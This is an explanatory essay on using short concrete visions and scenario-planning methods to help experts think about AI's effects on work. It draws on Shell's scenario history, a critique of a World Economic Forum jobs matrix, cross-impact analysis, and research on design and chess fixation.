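# Using short, concrete visions of the future to help experts think about AI scenarios

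## What a vision of the future is and why experts are given one

A vision of the future is a short narrative, from a paragraph to a few pages long, that describes one hypothetical future in concrete detail. Some authors call it a vignette. In foresight exercises, where a group explores possible futures together, organisers give participants visions as a starting point or ask them to write their own. The practice developed from scenario planning, in which planners build several possible futures from the forces that shape a question and test decisions against them. American military analysts began scenario planning in the 1950s, and the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell made it famous in the 1970s. In the 2020s, think tanks, research institutes and the World Economic Forum have used visions with economists, engineers and officials who have to think about artificial intelligence (AI).

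Claims about AI's future often come in abstract form. Take "AI does most paid work". An expert who hears this can ask when it will happen, how likely it is and which jobs will go first. Here is a concrete version of the same claim, invented for illustration:

> In 2045 a nurse in Leeds works nine hours a week, because patients still ask for a person at the bedside. The rest of her income is a monthly payment funded by a city tax on computing power. Her nineteen-year-old son has never applied for a job and spends his days campaigning for a seat on the council that decides who may build on the site of a former call centre.

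These details raise questions that the abstract claim does not, because the abstract claim is compatible with every possible answer to them. Why does a city pay, and what happens in a city with no data centres to tax? Who sets the payment, and can the nurse lose it? Do her nine hours count as work if a machine could do them and the patients just like her better? What does a nineteen-year-old have to do before other people treat him as an adult? Why do people still fight over land when labour costs almost nothing?

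Experts have disagreed about at least one of them. The World Economic Forum's *6 positive AI visions for the future of work* (2021) summarises workshops and interviews with more than 150 people, including economists and science-fiction authors, who disagreed about what would count as "work" in such a future. The abstract claim leaves that word undefined. Techdirt's *How We Created A Virtual Workshop*, an organiser's account of one event in the same project, describes groups listing what would become abundant or scarce and later asking whether their world would still have jobs.

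But the concrete version contains assumptions that experts may not think to question. In it, Leeds still has a city government that can collect a tax, and a group could spend the whole afternoon discussing the tax rate without asking whether cities would still govern anything.

### Forecasts, scenarios and visions

A forecast is a statement about what will happen, or how likely it is to happen, that people can later score against events. An example is "There is a 30% chance that by the end of 2045 AI systems will do more than half of the tasks people were paid for in 2025." *Scenario Planning* (Peterson, 2003) defines a forecast as the best estimate from a particular method, model or individual. It distinguishes this from a projection, which has the form "if this, then that" and does not need to include a probability.

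A scenario is a description of one possible future, usually one of a set, and its author doesn't claim it will happen. It doesn't have to be a story, so a table of oil prices and growth rates under three policies can be a set of scenarios. A vision is always a narrative about specific people, places and institutions. The nurse's Leeds could be one of four scenarios, told in detail, or it could stand alone.

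Not everyone keeps to these meanings. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), an attempt at a user's guide to the field, calls "scenario" a basic but contested concept that can mean either a future state or the development leading to it. The guide also applies the word to predictive work because many practitioners do, though it acknowledges that the early scenario writers would have rejected this use.

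The same guide sorts scenario studies by the user's question: what will happen, what can happen, or how a specific target can be reached. Exploratory scenarios address what can happen. Normative scenarios address how to reach a target, and describe a future that somebody wants. *The field of scenarios*, by Goeminne and Mutombo, also calls the normative mode "visionary", which can be confusing because a vision can also show a future that nobody wants. In 2026 the SCRIPTS research cluster in Berlin published three short stories about AI, two of them set in Berlin in 2036. SCRIPTS's *Contested Futures* (2026) labels the three stories dystopian, utopian and ambivalent.

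Two examples from RAND, an American research organisation, show how the choice affects participants. In *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance*, Lempert, Welburn and colleagues (2025) gave 12 participants two accounts of human flourishing in 2045 and asked how the world had got there, a normative method called backcasting. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises that open with an acute national-security crisis on the way to a future transformed by AI. Participants work out what the crisis implies and how to respond. Objecting that the future was unlikely would have missed the point of the first exercise, but the objection has more force in the second kind, because an organiser who wants to prepare a government for a crisis has to care somewhat whether it could occur.

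One reason to give experts a vision of the future, rather than simply ask them for forecasts, is that forecasts about AI mostly concern what systems will be able to do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews how people predict the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. It finds that most methods forecast when a system will demonstrate a capability, and fewer forecast when firms will deploy it or how society will change. The review suggests that narrative methods may be especially useful for thinking about breaks from trend, and points to cyberspace and the attention economy as ideas that fiction explored before they became real. These examples are thin support because they leave out all the fiction whose ideas never became real.

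### From nuclear war to the oil market

SRI's *Scenario planning* notes that Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, is widely credited with originating the method. Kahn studied thermonuclear war, which had no past cases to count. He later directed his own think tank, the Hudson Institute. *The Use of Scenarios*, a 1967 text by Kahn and Anthony Wiener that is now on the institute's website, gives their reasons for writing scenarios. One was that scenarios could serve as artificial case histories where real ones were few.

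Two of Kahn and Wiener's other reasons for using scenarios matter more for visions. They thought scenarios were one of the most effective tools against "carry-over" thinking, the habit of picturing the future as much like the present, even when everybody agrees that the two must differ. They also noticed that analysts who think abstractly can end up working out no details, because any future has countless possible ones and no particular set seems especially worth the effort. A scenario forces the analyst to choose some, and Kahn and Wiener held that even a few arbitrarily chosen cases could teach a great deal.

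By the end of the 1960s, companies had their own reasons to be interested in scenarios. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017), a history based on archival research, describes corporate planners who had come to distrust forecasts because they only extended recent economic data. Energy firms had invested heavily in chemicals and nuclear power because forecasts predicted growth, and ended up with chronic overcapacity.

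Shell's planners reached a similar view and brought in Pierre Wack, the former head of planning at the French subsidiary. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), his task was to win the attention of the most senior executives, which he tried to do by telling plausible stories about how Shell's business environment might develop. His own account in *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) is mostly about how hard that was.

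The first attempts failed. In France, Wack's team combined two obvious uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would liberalise the oil market, to get four scenarios. These produced only simplistic strategies that contradicted one another. The central planners then wrote four scenarios for the whole company. In one, existing trends continued; in another, oil-producing governments tripled the tax they took; in a third, economic growth halved; and in the fourth, demand shifted towards coal and nuclear power. The set was internally consistent and covered a wide range, but top management could draw no strategic thinking or action from it.

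In Wack's account, Shell's managers could cope with uncertainty. They routinely staked $5 million or $50 million on exploratory wells without knowing what they would find, but in drilling they had geological theory and comparable rock formations to reason with. The scenarios had given them "raw uncertainties" and nothing to base a judgement on.

So the planners looked for what Wack called predetermined elements, events that have happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to arrive. In his example, anyone who knows that heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges can predict that something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days and at Benares several days later. For oil, the planners studied each producing country's interests. Saudi Arabia had huge reserves but could not usefully spend the income from pumping at the rate the West expected. Iran's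 reserves would soon start to fall, which gave it reason to raise prices and perhaps pump less. Producers would therefore restrict supply out of self-interest, whatever their feelings about the West.

In September 1972 the planners showed top management two families of scenarios. The first described a supply disruption in 1975, when a price agreement with the producers was due for renegotiation. The second assumed that enough oil would be available and described what would have to happen for this to be true. One of these, the "three-miracles" scenario, required large oil finds in every province at once (the exploration staff gave each province a 30% chance individually), producer governments happy to exhaust their reserves for the consumers' benefit, and no war or accident in a system without any spare capacity. Wack credits the second family with winning the executives' attention, because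 it undermined assumptions many of them had relied on.

The 1972 scenarios got attention, but Wack reckoned that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on them. He concluded that scenarios had to change the mental model of the world within which a manager makes decisions, which he called a microcosm. A well-argued document does not change that model. The 1973 scenarios therefore made the disruption the baseline and compared Shell to a canoeist who hears white water around the bend. They also described the consequences for each group's own business. Managers in exploration and production heard that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and those in refining and marketing heard that theirs was about to become a low-growth industry.

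The embargo came that October, two years before the disruption in the 1972 scenarios. Wack reports that the redesigned scenarios worked, but he also says that the events of October convinced any managers who still doubted, so the effect of the scenarios can't be separated from the effect of the crisis in his account. It is also one participant's memoir, written over a decade later. *Revisiting and extending our understanding of Pierre Wack's the gentle art* (Burt, 2010) notes that Wack's 1985 articles are among the most frequently cited in the field and that little empirical research has followed them up. According to the business magazine strategy+business, most companies that create scenarios find it difficult to make effective decisions with them.

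Shell's example is a limited guide to using short visions of an AI future for two further reasons. Wack's scenarios were based on months of analysis and included figures for volumes and prices, so their effect, whatever it was, is weak evidence of what a single page of narrative can do. Also, by 1973 his team was in effect forecasting a disruption, not just describing possibilities. The planners did not know when it would come or how much prices would rise, but they "knew it would happen".

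### Three claims and a worry

Advocates make three claims for visions. The first is that a vision helps experts rely less on familiar concepts, so that they stop describing 2045 with the jobs, firms and ministries of today. Kahn and Wiener made this point about carry-over thinking. Lempert and colleagues hope so too, but they doubt that describing a future is enough for AI, because the changes could be too large to imagine. So they added three historical case studies to their two visions.

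The second claim is that a vision gives everyone in a group the same thing to discuss. People who disagree about "AI and jobs" may be picturing different things, but if they have all read the same page, they can at least point to the sentence they reject. Partnership on AI's *Planning for more than one future* describes a workshop on AI and labour that started from scenario material the organisers had spent months preparing. The participants disagreed sharply over financing, over whether their ambition matched the scale of the change, and over how likely each scenario was. The organisers found these disagreements productive, but they had no group working without scenarios for comparison. The disagreement about likelihood also suggests that some participants were treating the scenarios as forecasts.

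Third, a vision exposes hidden assumptions. *The critical role of history in scenario thinking* (Bradfield, Derbyshire and Wright, 2016) cites a literature review that lists challenging conventional thinking as one of the three main aims of scenario methods, along with improving understanding of causes and improving decisions. The three-miracles scenario is the clearest example of how a vision might expose an assumption. At Shell, it sounded like common sense that supply would keep up with demand, until somebody wrote down everything that had to go right for that to happen.

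The main worry is that a vivid story persuades beyond its evidence. Scenarios are meant to be vivid, and *The current state of scenario development* (2007), a survey of techniques, praises a good scenario as one that "grabs us by the collar". Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, thinks that tools for exploring futures can widen the range people consider and give them a shared language. But he warns that fictional narratives about AI can anchor readers to extreme or misleading stories and keep more nuanced ones from getting attention. A structured procedure may not prevent this. *Polyscene* (2026), a paper on scenario planning, reports mixed evidence that the method counters anchoring and tunnel vision. It also notes that a workshop's attention can drift to whichever futures feel most familiar, which would keep the exercise from widening the range people consider. Townend,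 Baden and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipating futures*, argue that narratives also change as others take them up, and that people can hijack them.

Kahn and Wiener addressed a version of the objection in 1967, when they replied to critics who said that scenarios could be so far from reality as to mislead. They said that nobody uses a scenario to make predictions. But that reply covers only what the writer intends. A reader can know that the nurse in Leeds is made up and still come away thinking that a city tax on computing power is more likely than they thought before.

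## How scenario planning works, step by step

A made-up vision like the nurse in Leeds can contain anything, whereas scenario planning limits the invention by making a group rank the forces behind a question before it describes any future. The usual version grew out of the work at Shell. Peter Schwartz, who ran scenario planning there in the 1980s, popularized it in his best-seller *The Art of the Long View* (1991). Schoemaker (1995), in *Scenario Planning: A Tool for Strategic Thinking*, recommended the method to managers as a remedy for overconfidence and tunnel vision, and Kees van der Heijden, another Shell planner, published his own account in 1996. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, call this approach "intuitive logics" and treat it as the standard one. Handbooks number the steps differently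 but keep them in nearly the same order.

### From a decision to two uncertainties

Scenario planning starts with a decision. Suppose (the case is invented) that a college in Leeds has to decide in 2026 whether to borrow £12 million for a building for its office-skills courses. The people making the decision set it out along with what they currently believe. Mind Tools, a management-training site, includes these beliefs in its outline of Schwartz's steps. They then use both to form a question with a date, which here is whether employers around Leeds will still hire people for office work in 2036.

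A question like "What will AI do to education?" is too broad because almost every trend bears on it, so the group can't dismiss any as irrelevant. The step also fails if the people responsible for the decision don't take part. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, blame this for the failure of Shell's early scenarios, which a small group of central planners in London wrote without involving enough top leaders. Wack blamed the scenarios themselves because they gave managers nothing to reason with. Both explanations could be right, and one company's history isn't enough to separate their effects.

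Next, the group lists driving forces, the trends and factors that shape how its question turns out. It draws on reading, interviews and checklists. RIVM, the Dutch public-health institute, has planners map how the main variables affect one another and then scan for forces with a checklist called DESTEP (demographic, economic, social, technological, ecological and political). Planners then sort the resulting long list into clusters. Scenario researcher George Wright's slides describe an eight-stage version in which they also write down two extreme but plausible outcomes for each cluster. However, a checklist only prompts for kinds of force that somebody has already named. College staff who reach "economic" will write down wages and vacancies, and may never ask whether firms will still have accounts departments in 2036.

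Third, the group ranks the forces by scoring each one for importance and uncertainty. One version, described by the arts and futures collective FoAM, uses a scale of one to ten. The number of sixteen-year-olds in Leeds in 2036 matters a great deal to the college, but it can be estimated closely because those children are already alive, so it goes into every scenario. Whether AI systems will take over payroll and invoicing matters just as much, but nobody knows the answer, so it remains a candidate for the next step. The group drops forces that hardly matter.

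The scoring step can defeat the purpose of scenario planning, because the people scoring the forces are the ones whose assumptions the exercise should test. If they all feel sure how a force will develop, they will give it a low score for uncertainty, even if they are wrong. Oil supply might well have been such a force at Shell in the early 1970s.

The group chooses its critical uncertainties, usually two, from the forces that remain and defines the two ends of each. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) advises planners to look at how the drivers influence one another before they choose. If the college picked "how much office work AI does" and "how many office staff local firms employ", it would have nearly the same uncertainty twice, and two of the four combinations would be hard to imagine. Badly defined ends cause a different problem. For the pace of AI adoption, UNDP's own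 guide suggests "Rapid, equitable adoption" at one end and "Slow, uneven adoption" at the other. This combines speed and fairness and leaves no place for adoption that is fast and unfair, the future many people worry about most.

### From four boxes to a decision

The fifth step is mechanical. Planners combine each end of one uncertainty with each end of the other and draw the four combinations as a two-by-two matrix. Each box contains the simplest statement of what a scenario is about, which Bishop, Hines and Collins call a kernel in *The current state of scenario development*. The tidy diagram can make a group feel obliged to fill all four boxes, even if one of them makes no sense.

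The sixth step is to write the scenarios. The writers take a kernel, add the near-certain trends and any leftover forces that seem relevant, and turn them into an account of how the world gets from the present to 2036. A common failure is to describe the world in 2036 without explaining how it got there. Another is to produce one optimistic scenario, one pessimistic one and two forgettable ones.

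Then the group tests its decision against each scenario. The college could draw a table with its options down the side (build, lease rooms, do nothing) and the four futures along the top, and write in each cell how that choice would turn out. Leasing might be the second-best option in every future without being disastrous in any, which the college could not have learned from a single forecast. But many organisations never really do this step. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study of public reports from 24 large Australian companies that used climate scenarios. Most gave little detail on how the scenarios informed strategy, and only some could point to a concrete change in investment, business model or risk management.

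Sometimes leaders reject the scenarios before testing anything. In 2005, a new director at NASA's Johnson Space Center asked for a twenty-year strategy, according to a case study by Chermack and colleagues. A team from outside the leadership wrote three futures that took commercial and foreign space programmes into account. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and at a retreat in 2006 they rejected the futures and wrote their own, organised around destinations as NASA's plans had always been. Companies now fly NASA's astronauts to orbit. Chermack and colleagues credit the rejected futures with later partnerships and a new post of chief technologist, but their account relies partly on one author's three decades inside NASA, and NASA might have made those changes anyway.

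Even a willing organisation may find scenarios too imprecise for the decision it faces. Smit and Moraitis argue in the same special issue that scenarios often lack the numbers a company needs to set a bid or time an investment. They combine scenarios with formal models of the value of waiting and of how rivals will respond.

The last step is to choose early signs to watch. FoAM's *The Schwartz/Global Business Network Approach* has participants first discuss which scenario they find most probable and which they like or dislike, then look for signals in the present that point towards one or another. A useful sign has to differ between scenarios. The college could track the number of payroll jobs advertised around Leeds. The number of local firms that say they use AI wouldn't help, because it could rise in all four scenarios. This step also fails when nobody has the job of checking the signs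 after the workshop ends.

### Four futures for jobs in 2030

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) uses the matrix to describe how AI might affect jobs by 2030. The Forum drew on workshops and consultations with chief strategy officers and other experts. One axis is AI advancement, the pace and scale of progress in AI's capabilities and autonomy. The other is workforce readiness, the supply of skills workers need in an economy built around AI.

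| | Limited workforce readiness | Widespread workforce readiness |
|---|---|---|
| **Exponential AI advancement** | *The Age of Displacement*: firms automate faster than workers can retrain, and unemployment spikes | *Supercharged Progress*: productivity soars, many jobs vanish, and people direct teams of AI agents |
| **Incremental AI advancement** | *Stalled Progress*: gains go to a few firms and places, and routine workers lose out | *Co-Pilot Economy*: most industries use AI to assist people, and change comes gradually |

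The scenario in each box is fairly specific. In Supercharged Progress, world economic growth approaches double digits, and pay in care and hospitality slowly falls as displaced workers compete for those jobs. In The Age of Displacement, technology does more than half of all work tasks, up from 22% in 2025, and close to 90% in the most exposed sectors. In the Co-Pilot Economy, more than 40% of skills change. In Stalled Progress, many highly skilled workers gain bargaining power because firms can't find enough of them.

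The Forum doesn't explain how it chose the axes. The nearest thing to a ranking is a survey of chief strategy officers about the next five years, in which 72% counted the commercialisation of AI and other new technologies among the most impactful trends and 24% counted talent shortages and workforce transformation. The survey didn't measure how uncertain these trends are. In its closing advice, the Forum calls the convergence of AI and robotics "a critical uncertainty", but robotics isn't one of the axes.

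The diagram has no axis for who owns the AI either, although ownership matters a lot in the stories. In Supercharged Progress, competition from open-source models keeps AI agents cheap. In The Age of Displacement, a handful of "state-like companies" control the leading models, the computing power and the data, and they determine what automation costs. AI advances exponentially in both futures, so according to the diagram they differ only in workers' skills. But there is no obvious reason why better-trained workers would stop a few companies from controlling AI. Ownership is a third, unmarked uncertainty, so a reader who compares the two futures can't tell how much of the misery in The Age of Displacement comes from poor training and how much from concentrated ownership.

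Both incremental futures also include a mid-2020s crash in the stock market value of AI companies, and neither exponential future does. So people using the set don't have to consider a crash followed by rapid progress, or slow progress with continued investment.

Other assumptions are the same in all four boxes, so comparing the boxes doesn't prompt anyone to question them. Displacement and some form of inequality rise in every future. The readiness axis also assumes that trained people will have something to do. Even in Supercharged Progress, workers oversee hundreds of "digital employees". If AI systems could do the overseeing too, skills would stop making much difference and the two exponential futures would become one. An employer planning four years ahead may reasonably leave that possibility out, but a group using the same matrix to discuss the 2040s would be applying today's idea of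 a job to every future it considered.

The early signs are the weakest part. The Forum lists eight indicators and shows which way each would move in each future, but cautions that these directions are illustrative. For AI capability, it uses the average score of the five best models on MMMU, a test of questions that combine text and images. The starting value is 84.2 out of 100, so the score can rise by at most 15.8 points whether progress is incremental or exponential. AI literacy has no starting value because no standard global measure exists. A company trying to tell which future it was heading for would struggle to place itself on either axis.

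The Forum finishes with nine "no-regret" strategies meant to help in any of the futures, such as "Start small, build fast, scale what works". This advice is so general that it's hard to see why anyone needed four scenarios to reach it. The advice for particular futures is more useful because it conflicts. For Supercharged Progress, the Forum advises companies to redesign their business models around networks of AI agents, while for Stalled Progress it advises them to build financial buffers and focus on core markets. Companies can't fully do both on one budget, and using the scenarios at least makes them confront that choice.

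### Putting probabilities on the combinations

A two-by-two matrix gives its four futures equal space, whatever their chances. Cross-impact analysis, which Olaf Helmer and Ted Gordon originated, does the opposite. Experts estimate how likely each of several events is, then how likely each would be if another one happened. Take two invented events for the college:

- A: by 2036, AI systems do most payroll and invoicing in British firms.
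- B: by 2036, the law requires a qualified person to check any accounts that AI prepares.

Suppose the experts give A a probability of 60% and B a probability of 30%. They add that A has a 20% chance if the law passes and a 60% chance if it doesn't. Each number sounds sensible, but they can't all be true, because probabilities must obey this rule:

P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × P(not B)

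The right-hand side comes to 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.48, but the experts said 0.60, so they need to change at least one estimate. They could lower the probability of A to 48%, or keep it at 60% and raise the probability of A without the law to about 77%. The arithmetic doesn't show which change is right, but it exposes a contradiction that they could easily have missed in a discussion.

If they settle on 48%, AI takes over the work with no law in 42% of cases, neither event happens in 28%, the law passes and AI doesn't take over in 24%, and both happen in only 6%. A matrix would give all four combinations equal space.

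With more events, analysts use a computer. It draws a random number between 0 and 1, counts an event as having happened if its probability is higher than that number, and adjusts the other probabilities. It repeats this process many times and records how often each event occurs. The experts' work grows quickly with the number of events. Ten events need ten starting estimates and ninety conditional ones, even without estimating the effects of an event not happening. The estimates are still only judgements, and the method can't identify events missing from the list. It also produces forecasts, which advocates of the matrix usually want to avoid.

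The French school, which calls its approach *la prospective*, also uses formal tools. Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel founded it, and Michel Godet later built software for it that analyses the structure of a problem and the positions of the parties involved. Two of his programs generate scenarios. One of them, MORPHOL, does morphological analysis, in which each uncertainty is a column of possible states and a scenario combines one state from each column. For a study of jobs, the columns might be AI progress, workforce readiness, robotics, ownership of AI and regulation. With three states in each, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations. That is too many to write up, so users tell the program which states can't go together and which combinations they think more likely. Ruling out a single pair, such as slow AI progress with rapid progress in robotics, removes 27 combinations.

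Godet's other program, SMIC PROB-EXPERT, is a form of cross-impact analysis. It adjusts the experts' estimates until they are consistent with the rules of probability, then ranks the scenarios. It can also show which experts favour which scenarios and whose judgements are most alike. That would be valuable in a group of AI experts, because a matrix they have all agreed on can hide that half of them think one box is absurd.

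Bishop, Hines and Collins point out that the two-by-two matrix is a small case of morphological analysis, with two columns and two states in each. They think the larger version is less common because it is more complicated.

### Whether two axes settle the answer too early

Choosing the axes gives a group its four futures in outline, and all the later steps work within them. Bishop, Hines and Collins find it "devilishly hard" to capture the future's uncertainties in two dimensions. FoAM teaches the matrix but admits that it rarely produces surprises and tends to give exaggerated versions of the present. Schultz, Crews and Lum (2012), in *Scenarios: A Hero's Journey across Turbulent Systems*, relay a harsher criticism, that the axes create a "flatland" of futures in which people don't examine their current ideologies and worldviews closely enough. The Forum's jobs matrix fits that description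 fairly well, because its four worlds differ a great deal in how many people have work but hardly at all in what work is for.

Axes with opposite ends also draw attention to the extremes, the same danger Avin sees in fiction about AI. FoAM expects reality to fall somewhere across the four boxes, but people write up and remember the boxes themselves.

Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014), in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, offer a partial defence. They argue that planners from the same tradition use the matrix in two different ways. Some treat it as a grid, fixing the axes and filling in the boxes. Others treat it as a set of frames, where each box is a different way of seeing the situation, and they can redraw the axes when the stories show that something else matters more. On this view, early axes do little harm because they are provisional. Someone who noticed how much ownership matters in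 The Age of Displacement would replace the readiness axis with ownership, rewrite the futures, and see which advice still held.

The reply works only if groups go back. Ramirez and Wilkinson don't claim this is easy, and they want to debunk the "purported ease" that attracts unwary users to the matrix. FoAM recommends the Schwartz version partly because novice facilitators can run it, but a novice with one afternoon is the person least likely to discard the axes late in the session. Faster drafting might help, because a group has less reason to defend its first set of stories if a second takes an hour instead of a month. An article for MIT Sloan Management Review describes a faster process that uses generative AI, with examples from the Finnish food company Fazer and the insurer Unum.

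### What a story adds to a table of assumptions

In the standard procedure, the narrative comes at the sixth step, after the group has made most of the important choices. Bishop, Hines and Collins observe that most methods concentrate on the kernel and offer very little guidance on writing the story. Some exercises start with the narrative. In a technique called incasting, small groups read a paragraph about a rather extreme future, such as a green one or one that multinational corporations dominate, and work out what would happen to areas such as law, family life and education. The organiser has already decided which uncertainties matter, so the participants don't have to.

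A planner could also stop at a table instead of writing a story. A technique from SRI, the research institute, comes close to this. Each scenario heads a column, each row is a domain such as population or technology, and the group fills in the cells. Gaps are easier to see in a table than in a story, which can leave out education and still read well. Reading along a row also shows how one domain differs between futures.

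A table can list changes without explaining how they fit together. In The Age of Displacement, consumer confidence falls below its historical low while profit margins rise. These changes look compatible as two arrows in a table, but anyone writing the narrative has to decide whose margins are rising and who is still buying. In the Forum's narrative, the gains go to the few companies that control AI, which answers at least the first question.

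The same future has both mass unemployment and a shortage of talent. A story that includes both needs someone who is out of work while a nearby firm can't fill its posts. Say a payroll clerk in Leeds loses her job in 2029, aged fifty-two. Her old employer has eleven vacancies for people who can audit AI agents, and she would gladly take one. The training lasts a year, and the college has a long waiting list because it decided in 2026 not to put up a new building, a decision its table of options listed as a saving of £12 million.

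## Why experts fall back on familiar concepts, and what a concrete example changes

The payroll clerk loses her job to AI agents, but the rest of her story comes from the 2020s. She has a former employer, a vacancy to apply for, a college course and a waiting list. Psychologists call it fixation when people reuse familiar ideas in a task that calls for new ones. Organisers hope that a vision will counter this. Experiments suggest that a concrete example can help, but that people often copy it.

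### Tools for creatures without hands

In 1994 the psychologist Thomas Ward asked people to imagine animals on a distant planet. They drew creatures with eyes, legs and matching left and right sides, even when encouraged to use their wildest imagination. Ward's group later gave a similar task to 71 students and found that 99% of their creatures had at least one ordinary sense organ, 97% had at least one ordinary limb, wing or fin, and 91% were symmetrical.

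The students then wrote down what had influenced them. Forty-five named a particular Earth animal, and their creatures averaged 3.18 on a seven-point scale of originality, compared with 4.34 for everyone else's. A separate group of 30 students listed the first twenty animals that came to mind. The animals that came up early and often in these lists tended to be the ones the first group had used as models (the correlation was about 0.7, excluding humans). How typical an animal seemed made no difference, so people apparently started from whatever animal they thought of first.

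A follow-up experiment is closer to what happens when experts discuss AI. Ward's group asked 135 students to invent a tool for an intelligent alien species, and told 69 of them that the species had no arms, legs or other appendages, which should have ruled out most human tools. But 72% of those 69 students still started from a specific Earth tool, compared with 64% of the others. The most popular model overall was the hammer. The 69 students did adapt their tools to the species' body. Only 23% of their tools had handles, while 39% had a mouthpiece and 20% had a harness for the head or body.

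Suppose an organiser tells a group that by 2045 almost nobody works for pay. A labour economist proposes a job guarantee, and a union official proposes collective bargaining over the monthly payment that has replaced wages. Both ideas might be good, but the experts seem to have adapted institutions from a world where most people worked for pay, even though the organiser has ruled that world out.

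One objection is that the experiments cause some of the fixation they measure. *The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation* points out that the materials in such studies bring familiar examples to mind, as the word "animal" presumably does, so it uses abstract shapes instead. If the objection is right, it also matters for foresight exercises, because anyone who asks which jobs will exist in 2045 has already supplied the concept of a job.

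Most of the people in Ward's experiments were students, but professionals do something similar. In *Design fixation* (1991), David Jansson and Steven Smith gave engineering students and practising engineers design problems such as a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind cooks and a spill-proof coffee cup. Half of them also saw a drawing of a possible solution, which the experimenters presented as a guide to the format they wanted. The drawing contained deliberate faults, some of which broke the rules of the brief. The people who saw it tended to repeat its features, including the faults, even when the experimenters told them to avoid particular ones.

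*Exposure effects in design idea generation* notes that the effect appeared in four design problems and among experienced designers. The evidence on professionals is limited, though, as an outline of the paper on a Chinese mind-mapping site, 导图社区's *Design fixation*, lists only thirteen professional engineers, all volunteers from one company in Texas. Profession may matter too. When Purcell and Gero repeated the experiment with mechanical engineers and industrial designers, only the engineers fixated on the example. That might be a reason to invite people from several professions to a foresight exercise, but it is only one comparison.

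### Chess players and the familiar mate

It's hard to tell how much the example harmed the engineers' designs, because design problems have no single best answer. Chess makes such effects easier to measure, because a position can have a best answer and players have skill ratings. In *Inflexibility of Experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet showed 34 strong players a position and asked for the shortest way to win. The players could win with a five-move "smothered mate", a pattern that good players learn when young, or with a less familiar mate in three moves.

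All the players noticed the familiar smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. All six grandmasters found the shorter mate, which took three moves. So did three of the six international masters and two of the eleven masters, but none of the eleven candidate masters, who were still far better than the average club player. The researchers then moved one bishop so that the smothered mate no longer worked. Everyone who had missed the shorter mate now found it, so they had the skill to see it. With the familiar mate on the board, experts did about as well as players three standard deviations weaker did without it. A player that much weaker has almost no chance of beating them in a game.

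Experts underestimate how often players miss the shorter solution. The researchers showed both solutions to twelve other experts and asked how many players at each level would find the shorter one. For international masters they guessed 86%, when the real figure was 50%. They guessed 74% for masters (really 18%) and 59% for candidate masters (really 0%).

Players also can't tell that a familiar solution is directing their attention. In *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), the same three researchers tracked players' eye movements and found that those who said they were looking for a better solution kept looking at the squares that mattered for the one they already had. The effect lasted even when the familiar mate was no longer possible. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* reports that players who had seen the first position took 78 seconds to find the shorter mate in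 the second, while comparable players who hadn't seen the first took 37. An economist may likewise sincerely believe she is setting today's labour market aside while her attention stays on it.

Expertise doesn't simply make people rigid, since the strongest chess players didn't get stuck on the familiar move. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found that when the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it.

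Neither result is very reassuring for someone planning a discussion of 2045. Bilalić and colleagues think the best players escaped the familiar solution because they knew the rarer pattern well enough to recall it in a few seconds. Nobody has comparable experience of a world without paid work. A chess player can also discover that a move is a blunder by working out the replies, but experts discussing a job guarantee for 2045 can't find out during the meeting whether it would fail.

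An experiment with bridge players is a closer match. Frensch and Sternberg changed the rules of bridge and had experts and novices play against a computer. The experts had more trouble than the novices adapting to deep changes in the game's structure, although they still played better overall. Bilalić and colleagues object that a game with new rules is a new game, in which nobody is an expert. That's a fair criticism if the aim is to test whether experts are inflexible in their own field. But an expert on today's labour market who has to discuss 2045 is in much the same position as the bridge players. On this evidence, the expert is still worth asking but will struggle with deep changes, which are the ones that matter most.

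In 2010 the organisational researcher Erik Dane proposed that expertise can make people rigid because their picture of the field becomes very stable, which he called cognitive entrenchment. He expected less of it among people whose field keeps changing and people who give attention to tasks outside it. This is a theory, not an experimental result. It suggests that a pensions specialist whose rules have barely changed in twenty years should find it harder to imagine a different pension system than a machine-learning researcher would to imagine a different kind of model. Outside machine learning, the researcher has no expert picture to limit their thinking, but may well use the first idea that comes to mind, as Ward's students did.

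### Practising detail and copying detail

The best evidence that concreteness helps people think of new ideas comes from research on memory. Madore, Addis and Schacter (2015) had people practise recalling an event in detail before they took tests of creativity. Jacobs, in *How to Inspire Creative Thinking*, reports that the practice raised scores on a test that asks for alternative uses of objects. In both experiments, people came up with more categories of suitable use. Their scores on the other creativity tests didn't change.

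This result supports visions less than it might seem to. The details people recalled came from a past event and had nothing to do with the objects in the test, so nobody could copy them into an answer. But someone who reads about the nurse in Leeds and is then asked how people without wages might live can simply answer "on a city tax on computing power". The result better supports having experts write their own visions, or having them recall something in detail as a warm-up before they discuss the future.

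People copy the details of an example when those details can serve as answers. In 1993 Smith, Ward and Schumacher ran three experiments in which people invented toys and imaginary creatures. Those who first saw examples reused their features, and people in studies of this kind do so even when told not to copy. *Neural Representations of Conceptual Fixation during Creative Imagination* (Frith, Gerver and colleagues, 2022) describes a large body of research in which images of examples tended to constrain people's ideas.

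Ward, Patterson and Sifonis (2004) found that people produced more original ideas when the instructions led them to think in abstract terms instead of starting from specific examples. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to free experts from the present by giving them a page of specifics. The finding is also in some tension with Kahn and Wiener's complaint that abstract thinkers never get round to the details, although that complaint is about a different failure. Ward and his colleagues measured how far an idea departed from what people already knew, not whether it was definite enough to examine.

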